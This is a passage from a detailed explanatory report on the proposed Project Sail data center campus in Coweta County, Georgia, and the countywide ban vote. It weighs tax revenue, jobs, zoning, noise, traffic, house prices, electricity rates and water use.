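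The study does not cover spending on power lines and power plants or any fall in the price of nearby houses, and these costs would not appear in either budget.

Fisher also argues that without the campus, the land would realistically become housing rather than remain untouched forest. He told The Citizen that developers had discussed putting hundreds of homes on the land, and he compared the campus with 585 homes at $500,000 to $700,000 each. He says the county spends $1.16 on services for every dollar it receives from a new house.

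Based on his numbers, housing would probably be a small drain on county and school budgets. At an average price of $600,000, the homes would generate about $3.2 million a year in property tax for the two, before exemptions. If services cost 16% more than that, the shortfall would be about $500,000 a year. The financial case for Project Sail rests on the tens of millions of dollars it could bring in, and avoiding the cost of new houses adds very little.

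A bigger financial risk is that the county and schools would come to depend on one campus. Sullivan noted that a single taxpayer could pay for a fifth of their combined budgets. If they hired teachers and deputies with that money and the campus later emptied, they would have to raise taxes on everyone else or cut services.

### Jobs

Economic Impact Group estimated that the finished campus would employ about 270 people, with a total payroll of nearly $23 million. Pay would average about $85,000 per worker, but the site would have only about one job for every three acres. The firm expected many of the workers to live in Coweta already or to commute.

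Construction would probably employ more people, but only while it lasts. Residents expect about ten years of construction traffic. David Stamper, safety director at Danko Concrete, told the AJC that the project would be "huge for construction." Economic Impact Group did not estimate the number of construction jobs.

It may also have understated how much the companies would spend on construction. It counted only about 8% of the initial cost as real property. Columbus State University's *Economic and Labor Market Impacts Analysis of a Proposed Data Center Development*, a study of a $5.2 billion project elsewhere in Georgia, assumed that construction would account for 25%. But the two studies may just have classified power and cooling equipment differently.

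State auditors first credited Georgia's data centers with 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 permanent jobs in 2025, then cut those numbers to 8,505 and 1,641, according to GPB's *Error in state auditors data center review inflated job production* (2026). They did not explain the mistake. The new figures are almost exactly 30% of the old ones, and University of Georgia researchers had estimated that 30% of projects came because of the sales tax exemption. The corrected numbers therefore probably count only the jobs that the exemption created, not everyone who works on data centers in Georgia.

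Jobs are a much weaker reason than property tax to approve a data center. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Tax Exemption Summary Revised* (2025) put the cost to the state at $42,646 per job, and most of the jobs were in construction.

### What the county would give up

A yes vote would give up a possible net gain for Coweta, estimated in the developer's study at an average of $62 million a year, or about $86 million without an abatement. The actual loss could be much smaller if the project is delayed, some phases are never built or the property is assessed at a low value. The county would lose no existing revenue from Project Sail, because the campus has not been built.

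The countywide ban would also give up other possible revenue, including from data centers on land that is already industrial. Project Peach, which would cost about $1 billion, could pay roughly $9 million a year in taxes if the county taxed it at its full cost, and less as its equipment aged. No comparable forecasts are public for the other data centers proposed since April, so nobody can reliably estimate the total revenue the county would lose.

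The county would lose that revenue only if the Board would otherwise have approved the projects and developers would have built them. Fisher forecast 30 years of revenue for both Project Oak and Project Sail and called the result "a massive amount of money," but voted against Project Oak. He told White-Stevens that he judges each proposal on its own merits.

Swope points out that the ban need not be permanent, but a long delay could still cause Coweta County to lose the tax revenue permanently. Fisher said Atlas and Prologis had other options, and a company that builds in another county will pay its property tax there.

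## Whether the site is suitable

Opponents of Project Sail first argued that data centers belong on industrial land and that this tract is rural. Steve Swope, one of the opponents, had worked in airline technology and co-founded companies whose pricing software ran in large data centers, according to The Citizen's *Coweta Residents Mobilize Against Proposed Project Sail Data Center*. Shortly before the April vote, he told the paper that Coweta had plenty of undeveloped industrial land, particularly along Interstate 85. "We just want them in the right place," he said. Rob Cole, another opponent, had told commissioners much the same while they were drafting the data center ordinance, WSB Radio reported.

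Chairman Bill McKenzie shared this view well before he voted against the project. In May 2025 he said he was not against data centers "in the least" but wanted them in the county's industrial areas, according to WSB-TV.

### The charge of spot zoning

At the April hearing, one speaker called the rezoning "the definition of spot zoning," The Citizen reported. Spot zoning usually means zoning one piece of land in a way that doesn't fit the land around it, for the owner's benefit and without a good public reason. A mismatch with the surrounding land is not enough by itself to make a rezoning spot zoning, since many industrial parks started out next to farms.

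Coweta's rules call for a similar judgment. *Amendments*, the county's online copy of its rezoning rules, lists 14 factors for the Board to weigh, including the effect on neighboring property, consistency with the comprehensive plan, and "the possible creation of an isolated district unrelated to adjacent and nearby districts." The integrity of residential neighborhoods carries "great weight." The Board does not have to consider every factor, but the applicant has to prove that the change promotes the public welfare.

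The county's planning documents support the opponents' case. The land was zoned Rural Conservation, and the comprehensive plan labels the area "Rural Places," according to FOX 5 Atlanta. An industrial campus does not fit either designation. News reports do not say which standards McKenzie thought the project failed, apart from consistency with the plan.

Supporters reply that the plan is out of date. Commissioner Jeff Fisher told The Citizen that it "never took data centers into consideration" and that the county was about to adopt a new one that does. This explains why the plan has no category for data centers, but not why an industrial use should go in an area marked rural. Planners knew about factories and warehouses in 2021, and Fisher himself says the size of a data center makes it industrial or light industrial.

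Fisher also argued that the site fits the current plan because it touches an "employment center," apparently an area the plan sets aside for workplaces. Opponents said the connection was too narrow to count. Fisher answered, "You have to abut the property." The short shared boundary may satisfy the plan's wording, but it does little to show that the new district suits the land on its other sides.

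"Spot zoning" fairly describes the planning problem, but it is less certain to succeed as a legal claim. The term often suggests a single lot, while this tract covers more than a square mile. The county can also cite the power station and the promised tax revenue as public reasons for the change.

### Plant Yates

The developers cite Plant Yates as a reason to build on this site. JC Witt of Prologis told the Board that the plant made the site prime for industrial development, the AJC reported. Kent Mason, another Prologis executive, wrote in an email that the project was next to a generating station, "so not a pristine wilderness area."

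Fisher said he opposed the site for about six months but changed his mind after he visited and saw the power plant, the abandoned textile properties and the rail access. Brian Beck, who has lived off Wagers Mill Road for 20 years, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that people buy homes on the assumption that "we're protected by our zoning laws." By that reasoning, neighbors accepted one power plant but relied on the county's rules to keep more industry away.

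DeSmog found that less than 1% of the site's perimeter borders the plant. If the tract were square, its boundary would be about 4.6 miles long, and the shared stretch would be less than about 240 feet. The actual tract is irregular, so its boundary is longer, but the shared stretch is still short. Other neighbors include Sargent Baptist Church, some of Jacqueline Lassetter's relatives, and Ron Bockrath, a retired chemist who owns 50 acres.

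A short boundary with the plant weakens the claim that the land is already industrial in character. The boundary's length does not affect the electrical argument for the site, because power lines already cross the tract and a campus can use them.

Swope thinks Prologis chose the site mainly to save money. Building in one of the county's industrial areas could require long 500-kilovolt lines, which he said cost roughly $1 million per mile plus the right-of-way. At that rate, a 20-mile line would cost $20 million before the right-of-way, or about 0.1% of the $17 billion project. Even at five times that price, the line would be a small part of the budget. Delay and the difficulty of getting land for a line are therefore probably better reasons to build beside the plant than the line's cost.

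Swope also fears that Project Sail would be "the tip of the iceberg" for industry in western Coweta. Commissioners cited an old power station and the area's industrial history as reasons to allow the campus, so the next applicant could cite the campus as a reason to allow more industry.

### The undeveloped land and the housing alternative

Prologis's promise to build on less than 20% of the site, or about 166 acres, is plausible. The approved 4.34 million square feet of floor space would cover only about 100 acres even if every building had a single story.

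It is less clear what would protect the other 660 or so acres. The approval requires 300-foot buffers, which Hoodline's *Rural Coweta Shaken as County OKs Colossal Project Sail Data Center* (2026) describes as applying next to residential parcels. On a square tract of this size, a 300-foot strip along all four sides would cover about 157 acres. Protection for the rest depends on the site plan. The county's rules let the Board bind an owner to an approved site plan, but news reports mention only limits on the number and size of buildings. Those limits would keep most of the land free of buildings, but not necessarily wooded.

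Supporters argue that the land would not stay forest even without the project. Atlas president Jonathon Ward said the campus would be less invasive for neighbors than hundreds of homes, and Fisher said he would "rather have a building than homes" if nobody could see it. Fisher also said, "You cannot use other people's property as your form of serenity."

Fisher's example of 585 homes would put one home on every 1.4 acres, before subtracting land for roads, streams and wetlands. He suggested that the houses would not need a rezoning. If the Rural Conservation district's minimum lot size allows that many homes, a yes vote could eventually lead to a large subdivision. If it does not, a home builder would also need a rezoning from the Board, and commissioners could refuse. No one has publicly filed a competing housing plan, so without Project Sail the land could also become farms or a few large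 lots, or stay wooded for many years.

### Noise

The December 2025 ordinance has rules on noise, land, water and building design, WSB-TV (2025) reported. The ordinance and the 17 conditions on Project Sail were the Board's main response to worries about living next to a data center. The county is already working on more detailed rules for future proposals, according to Fisher's interview. It is unclear whether stricter rules would apply to a project that already has its zoning.

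Most of the everyday noise from a data center comes from cooling equipment, which runs day and night. News coverage of Coweta's rules gives no decibel limit. The approval calls for noise monitoring, according to Hoodline, whose article was written with AI assistance and gives no figures. Monitoring helps neighbors only if there is a limit to enforce. Residents had asked for "enforceable noise regulations" the previous summer, according to DeSmog's *Georgia County Puts Off Key Data Center Vote After Public Backlash* (2025).

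Noise limits elsewhere vary widely. In Georgia, Pike County's *Article 14. M 1 Manufacturing Light Amended* sets a limit of 65 decibels at the boundary with a home and lets the county order a sound study to check. Rush County (2026), in Indiana, lists a maximum of 60 dBA (decibels adjusted for human hearing) by day and 45 dBA at night. Pike's limit is roughly 20 decibels higher than Rush's night limit. That is a hundredfold difference in sound energy, which people hear as about four times as loud.

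A simple calculation shows why the limit matters as much as the buffer. In open air, sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Suppose a group of cooling fans measures 70 dBA at 100 feet:

| Distance from the fans | Approximate sound level |
|---:|---:|
| 100 feet | 70 dBA |
| 300 feet | 60 dBA |
| 600 feet | 54 dBA |
| 1,200 feet | 48 dBA |
| 1,800 feet | 45 dBA |

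At 300 feet, these fans would just about meet Rush County's daytime limit but far exceed its nighttime limit. The starting noise figure is invented. Walls and hills would lower the levels, and more fans would raise them. Limits in dBA also give little weight to the low-frequency hum that some residents fear, so the hum could annoy people even if a campus complied.

The public debate in Coweta has relied more on visits than on measurements. Lassetter visited the Citadel Campus, a huge data center complex near Reno, Nevada. McKenzie and Commissioner John Reidelbach also visited data centers, then voted on opposite sides. Night-time readings at a comparable campus, taken as far from it as the nearest homes are from Project Sail, would be much better evidence.

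### Backup generators

Data centers keep diesel generators for power failures and test them regularly. Residents worry about the exhaust as well as the noise, partly because an elementary school is nearby. Hoodline reported that the approval limits generator testing at night but did not give the permitted hours. Rush County allows testing only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. and requires operators to give adjacent owners 48 hours' notice.

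Generator testing could be frequent on a campus this large. If Project Sail had backup for its full 900 MW and each generator supplied 3 MW, it would need 300 generators. Testing them one at a time for half an hour a month would take 150 hours, which is most of the weekday working hours in a month. Operators could test several together, which would take fewer hours but produce more noise and exhaust at once.

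A limit on testing does not restrict generator use during a real power failure, when many generators could run through the night. Such failures are usually rare and short. But the number of generators and their pollution controls would affect neighbors' air more than the hour of the monthly test, and news reports of the conditions do not mention either.

### Construction traffic

Swope said estimates tied to the project include up to ten years of construction and 4,000 additional trips a day on Highway 16. Spread over 12 hours, that would be about one vehicle every 11 seconds. Traffic would probably vary from year to year because the developer expects to open the buildings in stages.

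The developer has to pay for and build full-sized roundabouts where State Route 16 meets Wagers Mill Road and Henry Bryant Road. These should make the junctions safer and reduce delays, but they will not reduce the number of trucks, and they would help least if they opened after the heaviest construction. The final ordinance also lets data centers face smaller roads than earlier drafts allowed.

Low traffic after construction is one of the better arguments for the campus. About 270 employees would make roughly 540 commuting trips a day, plus deliveries and visits by contractors. Traffic engineers commonly assume nine or ten trips a day for each detached house, so Fisher's 585 homes would generate more than 5,000. However, neighbors would first have up to a decade of heavy construction traffic from the campus.

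### The forest

Deer, muskrats and eagles live in the woods along Wahoo Creek, according to DeSmog. If Prologis keeps development within 20% of the site, or 166 acres, it would clear at least part of that area but could leave large areas of forest standing. A subdivision of 585 homes would probably break up more of the forest. Rural Conservation zoning allows farming and houses, so it never guaranteed that the trees would stay. The campus would be worse for wildlife than leaving the land alone but might be better than the housing Fisher describes.

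The developer must complete environmental analyses before it gets permits to disturb the land, Hoodline reported. Residents had wanted an environmental study before the rezoning, while a lobbyist for the project suggested doing it afterward. A study at the permit stage can lead to changes in drainage or the location of a building, but by then the Board has already decided that the site can be industrial.

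Chattahoochee Riverkeeper's *Project Sail Fact Sheet March 2026* (2026) invites nearby residents to help monitor water quality. Samples taken now would show the creek's condition before any clearing and make it easier to tell later whether mud or runoff from the site had harmed it.

### House prices

Neighbors expect their homes to lose value. Laura Beth, a co-founder of the opposition group, told DeSmog that the prospect of a large industrial site was already scaring away buyers. She and her husband have put off work on their house. Dennis Williams, who is 80 and plans to sell his land in a couple of years, told WSB-TV that he expected to get less for it.

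Fisher asked opponents for a study that "conclusively states" that data centers lower property values and said he had not seen one. That is a high standard, and the county's rules don't require opponents to prove harm, because the applicant has to prove that the rezoning is good for the public. The effect on the value of adjacent property is one of the factors the Board can weigh.

Good evidence on how data centers affect home prices is hard to get. Comparing homes near data centers with homes farther away can mislead, because developers choose places with highways and power lines, which also affect prices. A better study would follow sales at several distances before and after a campus was announced. It would also separate the nearest homes from the rest of the county, since tax revenue could raise prices countywide while noise lowered them next door.

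The gains and losses would fall on different people. At best, tax relief from the campus might save the owner of a $400,000 house about $1,000 a year. If a house of that value beside the campus lost a hypothetical 10% of its value, its owner would lose $40,000, or about 40 years of those savings. None of the reported conditions would compensate neighbors for any loss in their homes' value.

### If the campus closes

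The decommissioning condition requires the developer to prepare a plan to return the land to its natural state if the facility stops operating for 12 straight months. The Citizen reported that commissioners expected to revisit the details.

How useful the condition is will depend on those details. News reports do not mention a bond or other money set aside for the work. Without one, the county would depend on the owner being able to pay just when the campus had failed. It is also unclear what would happen if only some buildings closed, or if a company cleared the land and never opened anything. The condition as reported covers the buildings and the ground but not the zoning, so the restored land would apparently still be zoned Industrial.

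Under the county's rules, zoning conditions become part of the ordinance and bind later owners, so Prologis could not escape the duty by selling the campus. But a future Board could remove the condition by the same procedure it uses for any other zoning change.

### Project Oak

Location does not seem to be the only objection to data centers. Project Oak's site, off Walt Sanders Road, lies between two industrial areas and already has industrial zoning, which should have made the project easier to approve. But in August 2026 all five commissioners voted against it, including the three who had supported Project Sail.

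When the Board zoned the land industrial in 2024, it allowed only offices and warehouses and limited them to 2.1 million square feet. The developer wanted to add data centers to the permitted uses and exceed the size limit, White-Stevens reported. The project would also have required extending two roads, Coweta Industrial Boulevard and Amlajack Boulevard.

White-Stevens published an explanation from only one commissioner, Fisher. He said he had listened to the developer and local residents and "wasn't convinced" that the Board should change the existing conditions. He did not say which of the residents' concerns persuaded him. The other four commissioners may have had different reasons.

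Fisher's reasoning is hard to reconcile with his vote for Project Sail. He held the Project Oak developer to restrictions that the Board had adopted two years earlier, but he was willing to replace Rural Conservation zoning on Project Sail's much larger tract. He could answer that Project Sail had a power station next door, while the Project Oak owner could still build warehouses. Even so, Beck's argument that neighbors should be able to rely on existing zoning applies to both sites, and it prevailed only at Project Oak, the industrial site.

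The refusal also complicates McKenzie's position that data centers should go in industrial areas, though he may still hold it and have objected only to this project's size or roads. A campus can be too loud or too large for its neighbors even on industrial land. Someone who opposes Project Sail because of noise and generators may well oppose Project Oak too, but an objection to building on rural land doesn't necessarily apply to both.

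### From one site to the whole county

The location argument supports repealing the Project Sail rezoning but not banning data centers on industrial land, where Swope and Cole said they should go. Taken at face value, Swope's comments before the April vote are an argument against that part of the ballot question.

Fisher had predicted something like this. He said he came to believe that the opposition group would "fight us, even in the industrial areas," and that this helped persuade him to approve an imperfect site. The petition partly supports his prediction, though it came after the Board had rejected the group's argument about location. Some residents had also opposed all data centers from the start.

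Other counties have written rules on where data centers can go without banning them. Pike County allows them only on U.S. Highway 41 or in industrial parks. DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment* would allow large campuses only on land that the county's long-range plan marks for industry, and would keep data centers at least 500 feet from residential lots. Either approach would rule out a site like Project Sail's, which Coweta's plan marks as rural. Officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, told Fisher they regretted letting data centers spread so widely instead of concentrating them in selected areas.

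A voter who thinks the site is unsuitable needs a further reason to support the ban. One possible reason is that almost every industrial site in Coweta may be too close to homes for a large campus. Project Oak is some evidence of this, but it is only one case. Another is that the county's current standards are too weak to protect neighbors anywhere, so it should close every district to data centers until it has better standards. This second reason would justify a long pause more easily than a ban with no end date, and it is weakest for small data centers in industrial parks far from any house.

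## Electricity and water

Project Sail would draw about 900 MW, more than ten times what Coweta County's homes use. Opponents fear that households will pay for the power plants needed to meet that demand, and that the campus will strain the local water supply. A county ban would do little about electricity bills, because Georgia Power plans and sets prices for the whole state. Water use is a more local issue, but the developer has cut its forecast by 97% since the first filing.

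### How much power 900 MW is

A megawatt measures the rate at which a campus uses electricity. A campus drawing a constant 900 MW would use about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year (900 MW × 8,760 hours). DeSmog's comparison with 700,000 homes works out at about 11.3 megawatt-hours per home per year, which is reasonable for Georgia. The Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District's *Data Center Trends in Metro Atlanta and Considerations for Local Communities* uses a slightly different rule of thumb, 650 homes per megawatt, which would give 585,000 homes.

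The campus would probably average less than 900 MW over a year, since that is its demand at full operation. If it averaged 80% of that, it would use about 6.3 million megawatt-hours a year. Georgia Power would still need enough capacity to meet the peak.

Project Sail's projected electricity demand has fallen only 3% since the first filing, although the plan has gone from 13 buildings to nine. Atlas originally proposed buildings of 72 MW each, or 936 MW in all, according to Chattahoochee Riverkeeper's *Coweta County Project Sail Data Center FAQ* (2025). The current plan would need 910 MW, according to the group's updated *Coweta County Project Sail Data Center FAQ* (2026), so each building would use more electricity on average.

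Project Sail would need about 85% to 90% of the output of one reactor at Plant Vogtle, Georgia Power's nuclear station near Augusta. This estimate assumes that a reactor produces 1,000 to 1,070 MW, based on two published comparisons. *PSC won't delay key Georgia Power vote after Democrats' election wins* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) equates 10,000 MW with roughly ten Vogtle reactors, and *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026) says a 3,200 MW data center would need about three. The AJC reported in April that the campus would require more electricity than a nuclear reactor produces, which is slightly too high if the comparison is with Vogtle. FOX 5 Atlanta was closer in reporting that it would need "nearly" as much as a reactor produces.

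### Where the power would come from

Plant Yates, next door, could not supply the campus by itself. It can generate about 800 MW at its peak, Chattahoochee Riverkeeper estimates, and it already serves other customers. Georgia Power is adding three units there, and a yes vote in January would not cancel them. The Georgia Public Service Commission agreed in April 2024 to let the company build new gas- and oil-burning turbines at the plant, according to the environmental group Sierra Club (2024). The commission formally approved the three units on 29 August 2024, four months before Project Sail became public, according to a commission filing.

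The campus would draw power from the statewide grid, which Yates and many other plants feed. Kent Mason of Prologis told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the lines already on the site remove the need for miles of new ones, but Georgia Power is still building high-voltage lines elsewhere as part of its wider expansion.

The commission approved most of that expansion on 19 December 2025. It voted 5-0 to let Georgia Power add 9,885 MW, mostly for data centers and other large customers, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025). GPB News (2025) reported that the addition equals about 70% of the company's existing capacity and that around 6,000 MW will come from new gas turbines. Batteries and some solar make up much of the rest. Project Sail would use about 9% of the new capacity.

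DeSmog put the plan's cost at $16 billion, while some estimates reach $60 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia regulators won’t revisit approval of new power plants for data centers* (2026). The larger figure probably includes decades of financing and other costs on top of construction.

The commission's staff found that signed contracts justified only about a third of the increase Georgia Power requested. They warned that if data center revenue fell short, the company could be seeking more than $3 billion a year by 2030 for plants it did not need. Greenlink Analytics and Science for Georgia ran hundreds of thousands of simulations, and demand reached Georgia Power's forecast in about one in 500. The company's lawyer replied that customers had signed contracts for another 3,000 MW while the commission was reviewing the request. Georgia Power bases its forecast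 partly on deals it treats as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot fully check the forecast.

### Would households pay for it?

A large new customer can lower other customers' bills or raise them. Suppose a utility's existing customers pay $100 toward its plants and lines, and a new data center adds $50 of costs. If the data center pays $70, the other customers owe $80, but if it pays $40, they owe $110.

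Georgia Power expects the first outcome. Kim Greene, then its chief executive, argued that the state's planning system and consumer protections would keep data centers from raising bills (Greene (2026), in *Data centers raise electric prices and lower reliability, but not in Georgia*). Patty Durand argued the opposite the same month, writing that Georgia attracts data centers with industrial rates below the national average while residential rates rise, and that the state has no official consumer advocate on utility matters (Durand (2026), in *Data center expansion in Georgia has implications for consumers’ power bills*).

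The main protection is a rule the commission approved in January 2025 for new customers that need 100 MW or more. It lets Georgia Power charge them for the generation, transmission and distribution they require, as well as costs at their own site (Georgia Public Service Commission, 2025). Contracts can last 15 years instead of five and can set a minimum bill, which the customer owes even if it uses little power. If Project Sail's contract had a minimum of 80%, for example, the campus would pay for 720 MW even if it used only 300 MW.

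A developer cannot avoid the rule just by dividing a campus into smaller buildings. The threshold counts all of a customer's premises on one tract or adjoining tracts, according to the request Georgia Power filed. It is less clear what would happen if nine separate companies each bought power for one building. Project Sail's buildings, at about 101 MW each, would be barely over the threshold.

The rule leaves a lot to Georgia Power's discretion. It allows the company to include these terms but did not change the rates that data centers pay, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. When the Georgia Public Service Commission approved the rule, it required the company to use its discretion in a way "designed to protect existing customers from bearing any of the costs," according to a commission filing. But it is often hard to say which customer caused a cost when the same plants and lines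 serve everyone.

OpenAI, which plans the 3,200 MW data center near Savannah, promises in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* that under the commission's rules, the project's costs "cannot be passed on to existing ratepayers." The rule is meant to prevent this, but commissioners will decide in future rate cases how to divide the costs of the shared system.

The biggest gap in the protection is that Georgia Power expects to run the new gas plants for at least 45 years, three times as long as a 15-year contract. If data centers leave when their contracts end, other customers or the company's shareholders will have to cover the plants' remaining costs.

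### The promise of lower bills

In the December 2025 agreement, Georgia Power promised to use data center revenue to put "downward pressure" of $8.50 a month on household bills. The promise lasts three years, from 2029 through 2031, according to Mondaq's *Georgia Public Service Commission approves Georgia Power’s major generation expansion*. If the data centers do not come, the company must still provide the money, at its shareholders' expense.

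Downward pressure also does not guarantee a lower bill. Commission staff estimated that the expansion would add at least $20 a month in upward pressure, according to Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Lame duck commission sides with Georgia Power and data centers*. After subtracting the downward pressure, a household would still pay at least $11.50 more a month. The alliance opposed the expansion and the staff estimate was rough, so the actual increase could be quite different.

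Past rate increases don't settle whether data centers will raise household bills. The commission approved six increases in three years, which added $43 a month to the average household bill, according to *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026). But those increases came before the December 2025 expansion, and part of the money went toward the new reactors at Vogtle, which Georgia Power planned long before the AI boom.

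Bills have since risen more slowly. In July 2025 the commission extended the existing rate plan (Georgia Public Service Commission, *Order Granting Joint Petition of Georgia Power Company*, 2025), and in 2026 it approved a slight cut (Bryan County News, *Georgia Power to send smaller electricity bills after new rate agreement*). The savings may be brief, since filings show how Georgia Power could later pass data center costs on to consumers (Krugman, *Georgia Power Rates Dip, But the Savings Aren’t Likely to Last*, 2026). The next full rate case is due in 2028, when commissioners will have to decide who pays for much of the expansion.

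### A new commission

A different group of commissioners will decide that case. In November 2025, Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard each beat a Republican incumbent with about 63% of the statewide vote, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2025). A year later, Hubbard won a full six-year term and Shelia Edwards won an open seat. Democrats will hold three of the five seats from January 2027, the month of the Coweta vote, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026).

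Hubbard and Johnson tried to reopen the expansion in February 2026 but lost 3-2. Hubbard moved to withdraw approval for a 797 MW resource and at least 2,622 MW more because no customers had signed contracts for the power, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia PSC declines to rethink Georgia Power expansion for data centers*. Edwards could cast the third vote if the issue comes up again. But one commissioner has acknowledged that reversing earlier decisions will be difficult, according to 95.5 WSB's *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills* (2026).

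The new majority could more easily demand openness about contracts. Georgia Power said the OpenAI deal would cut a typical customer's bill by $15 a month but would not explain the details, according to *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (Sanders, 2026). The company released only a heavily redacted contract. Kann and Swartz reported that commission staff approved the deal in August with extra protections for ratepayers and some transparency provisions. No comparable contract for Project Sail is public.

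### Would a county ban change bills in Coweta?

Blocking Project Sail would probably not change household electricity bills in Coweta by much. Georgia Power charges households the same rates statewide, so those in Coweta would still help pay for its expansion. If Prologis or a competitor built in another county instead, the demand on the grid would be about the same. OpenAI's data center alone would need more than three times as much power as Project Sail.

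Even if nobody replaced the lost demand, household bills would change little and could rise or fall. Georgia Power's claim of a $15 monthly saving for 3,200 MW implies a saving of about $4 a month for 900 MW, which households would lose if the campus were never built. The alliance's figures imply that households would instead save about $1 a month, which is Project Sail's 9% share of a net increase of $11.50. Both calculations are crude, because costs and revenue do not rise evenly with each megawatt.

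Canceling a data center before Georgia Power builds a plant for it could save money, but canceling it afterward could leave fewer customers to pay for the plant. Critics raise this risk about the expansion, which could increase the five-year capital plan of Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, from $85 billion to $100 billion, according to *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* (Swartz, 2026).

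A ban could have more influence if many counties copied it and Georgia Power had to reduce its forecasts. The dispute over rates affects some Coweta households even less directly, because they buy electricity from a cooperative, Coweta-Fayette EMC, or from the city-owned Newnan Utilities, and the commission does not set those suppliers' rates.

### Evaporative and closed-loop cooling

A data center can remove heat from its servers in two main ways. In evaporative cooling, water absorbs heat as it turns to vapor. The Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District estimates that such a system can lose up to 80% of its water to the air instead of returning it to the river. Closed-loop cooling pumps the same mixture of water and glycol (an antifreeze) around a sealed circuit, and fans and chillers release the heat outdoors. This method uses far less water but costs more to install and run.

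Using less water for cooling therefore means using more electricity. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 910 MW campus at full power would produce about 21.8 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, so it would have to evaporate almost 9 million gallons a day to remove it all that way. Project Sail is currently forecast to evaporate 100,000 gallons a day, which would remove only about 1% of the heat. Equipment that runs on electricity would have to remove nearly all the rest. Cooling already uses around 30% of a typical data center's power, according to state planners at Georgia Water Planning.

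### How much water Project Sail would use

Project Sail's first filing forecast peak water use of 9 million gallons a day, a third of the 27 million gallons that the Coweta County Water & Sewer Authority may take from the Chattahoochee River each day. About 6 million gallons would have evaporated, and the rest would have gone to the authority's sewers.

The current plan calls for 300,000 gallons of water a day, about 1.1% of the authority's river allowance, and 200,000 of those gallons would go to the sewers. On this forecast, the campus would use less than a third of a Newnan water tower a day. Many people still use the old numbers. WSB-TV, for example, reported that the campus would empty six towers a day.

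The regional water district describes an unnamed project that cut its water use from 9 million gallons a day to 390,000 by switching to closed-loop cooling. This may be Project Sail at an earlier stage, since the starting figure is the same. The district warns that developers can still choose full evaporative cooling, though recent proposals have moved away from it.

The 300,000-gallon figure is a forecast, and it is unclear whether anything in the April approval would make it a limit. Prologis says on its website that it generally prefers closed-loop systems but considers other methods where customers or technology require them. Project Sail has no publicly known tenant. A future tenant might want a different system, although the county's ordinance would restrict that choice if the final version kept the draft's closed-loop requirement.

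A daily average is also of little use in judging what would happen in a drought. Metro Atlanta depends on one of the smallest surface water supplies of any large American metro area, and the district notes that data centers may ask for the same priority as hospitals. Swope asked WSB-TV who would get priority in a shortage. A written agreement between the campus and the water authority could specify this, but the station found that other Georgia counties had redacted the water figures in their agreements.

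### Is it like an office building?

Data center companies often compare their water use to an office building's. The industry gave WSB-TV a Virginia state study that found most data centers use about as much water as a large office building, less than 7 million gallons a year, or about 19,000 gallons a day.

At 300,000 gallons a day all year, Project Sail would use about 110 million gallons, as much as 16 of those office buildings. Each of its nine buildings would use about 12 million gallons, nearly twice the Virginia figure. The comparison with an office building holds better for evaporation alone, which would be about 4 million gallons a year per building.

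Prologis also says that, in general, each building with its closed-loop systems uses roughly as much water a day as "a single car wash." The forecast for Project Sail is about 33,000 gallons a day per building, which is hundreds of times what it takes to wash one car and would be a lot even for a busy car wash business.

Figures from other Georgia sites vary enormously:

| Site | Gallons per day | Basis |
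|---|---:|---|
| Google, Douglas County | About 1,000,000 evaporated | Company's annual report |
| Project Sail | 300,000 | Developer's forecast at peak |
| QTS, Fayetteville | Less than 173,000 | County's figures, during construction |
| Microsoft, Tyrone | 4,000 | Company's estimate |

Google's large campus evaporated 366 million gallons of water in a year and returned about 17% of what it took in, though Google says it built the site to run on recycled water.

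The QTS figure comes from Fayette County's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026), which puts the campus's water use at less than 1% of the 17.3 million gallons the county produces each day. The county had failed to connect some of the site's meters to its new billing system and later charged QTS for the past use. Most of the campus was still under construction, so its water use is a poor guide to what a finished site would use. Microsoft's estimate, published by the Town of Tyrone, is for a data center that does not exist yet. Coweta most needs a year of metered water use from a large, finished campus with closed-loop cooling, and none of these sites provides that.

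On the current forecast, Project Sail would use about as much water as 1,000 homes, assuming each home uses 300 gallons a day. The 585 houses that Commissioner Fisher described as the alternative would use about 175,000 gallons a day. A yes vote would save about 1% of the county water system's river allowance, or less if houses were built there instead.

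## Whether commissioners or voters should decide

A person's opinion of Project Sail need not determine whether they think the Board or a countywide vote should decide it. Commissioner Jeff Fisher holds that his job was to exercise judgment, not to conduct a referendum. Neil Sullivan disputed this in July 2026, writing in The Citizen's *A Referendum Could Settle the Project SAIL Debate* that a vote would give the commission "a clear direction forward."

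### The case for a vote

The size of the decision is one reason to ask voters. If Prologis builds the campus, a later Board could change the zoning but could not easily remove nine buildings. A yes vote is easier to reverse in law, because commissioners can amend the code, but it may be hard to reverse in practice if Prologis invests in another county instead.

Elections have also given residents little chance to judge the commissioners on Project Sail. Al Smith and John Reidelbach, who both voted for it, won their seats about eight weeks before Atlas's application appeared online and are not up for election again until 2028. Each commissioner represents one of five districts, so most residents cannot vote against any given commissioner who supported the project. The 12 January vote is open to every voter in the county.

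Opposition was also broad. Besides the 7,820 signatures presented to the Board in April, election officials certified 11,065 for the home-rule petition, about a tenth of the county's registered voters. An organizer told Sullivan that a commissioner had dismissed the opponents as a "small group". A tenth of the electorate is a large group for a county zoning dispute, but it is far from a majority, and the signatures don't show what the other nine-tenths think. An election would be a much better measure of what voters want.

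### Who had access to the commissioners

Residents also say that developers had better access to officials than they did. Much of the evidence comes from emails that DeSmog obtained through public records requests. They describe these contacts in 2025, while the project was under review and the county was writing its data center ordinance:

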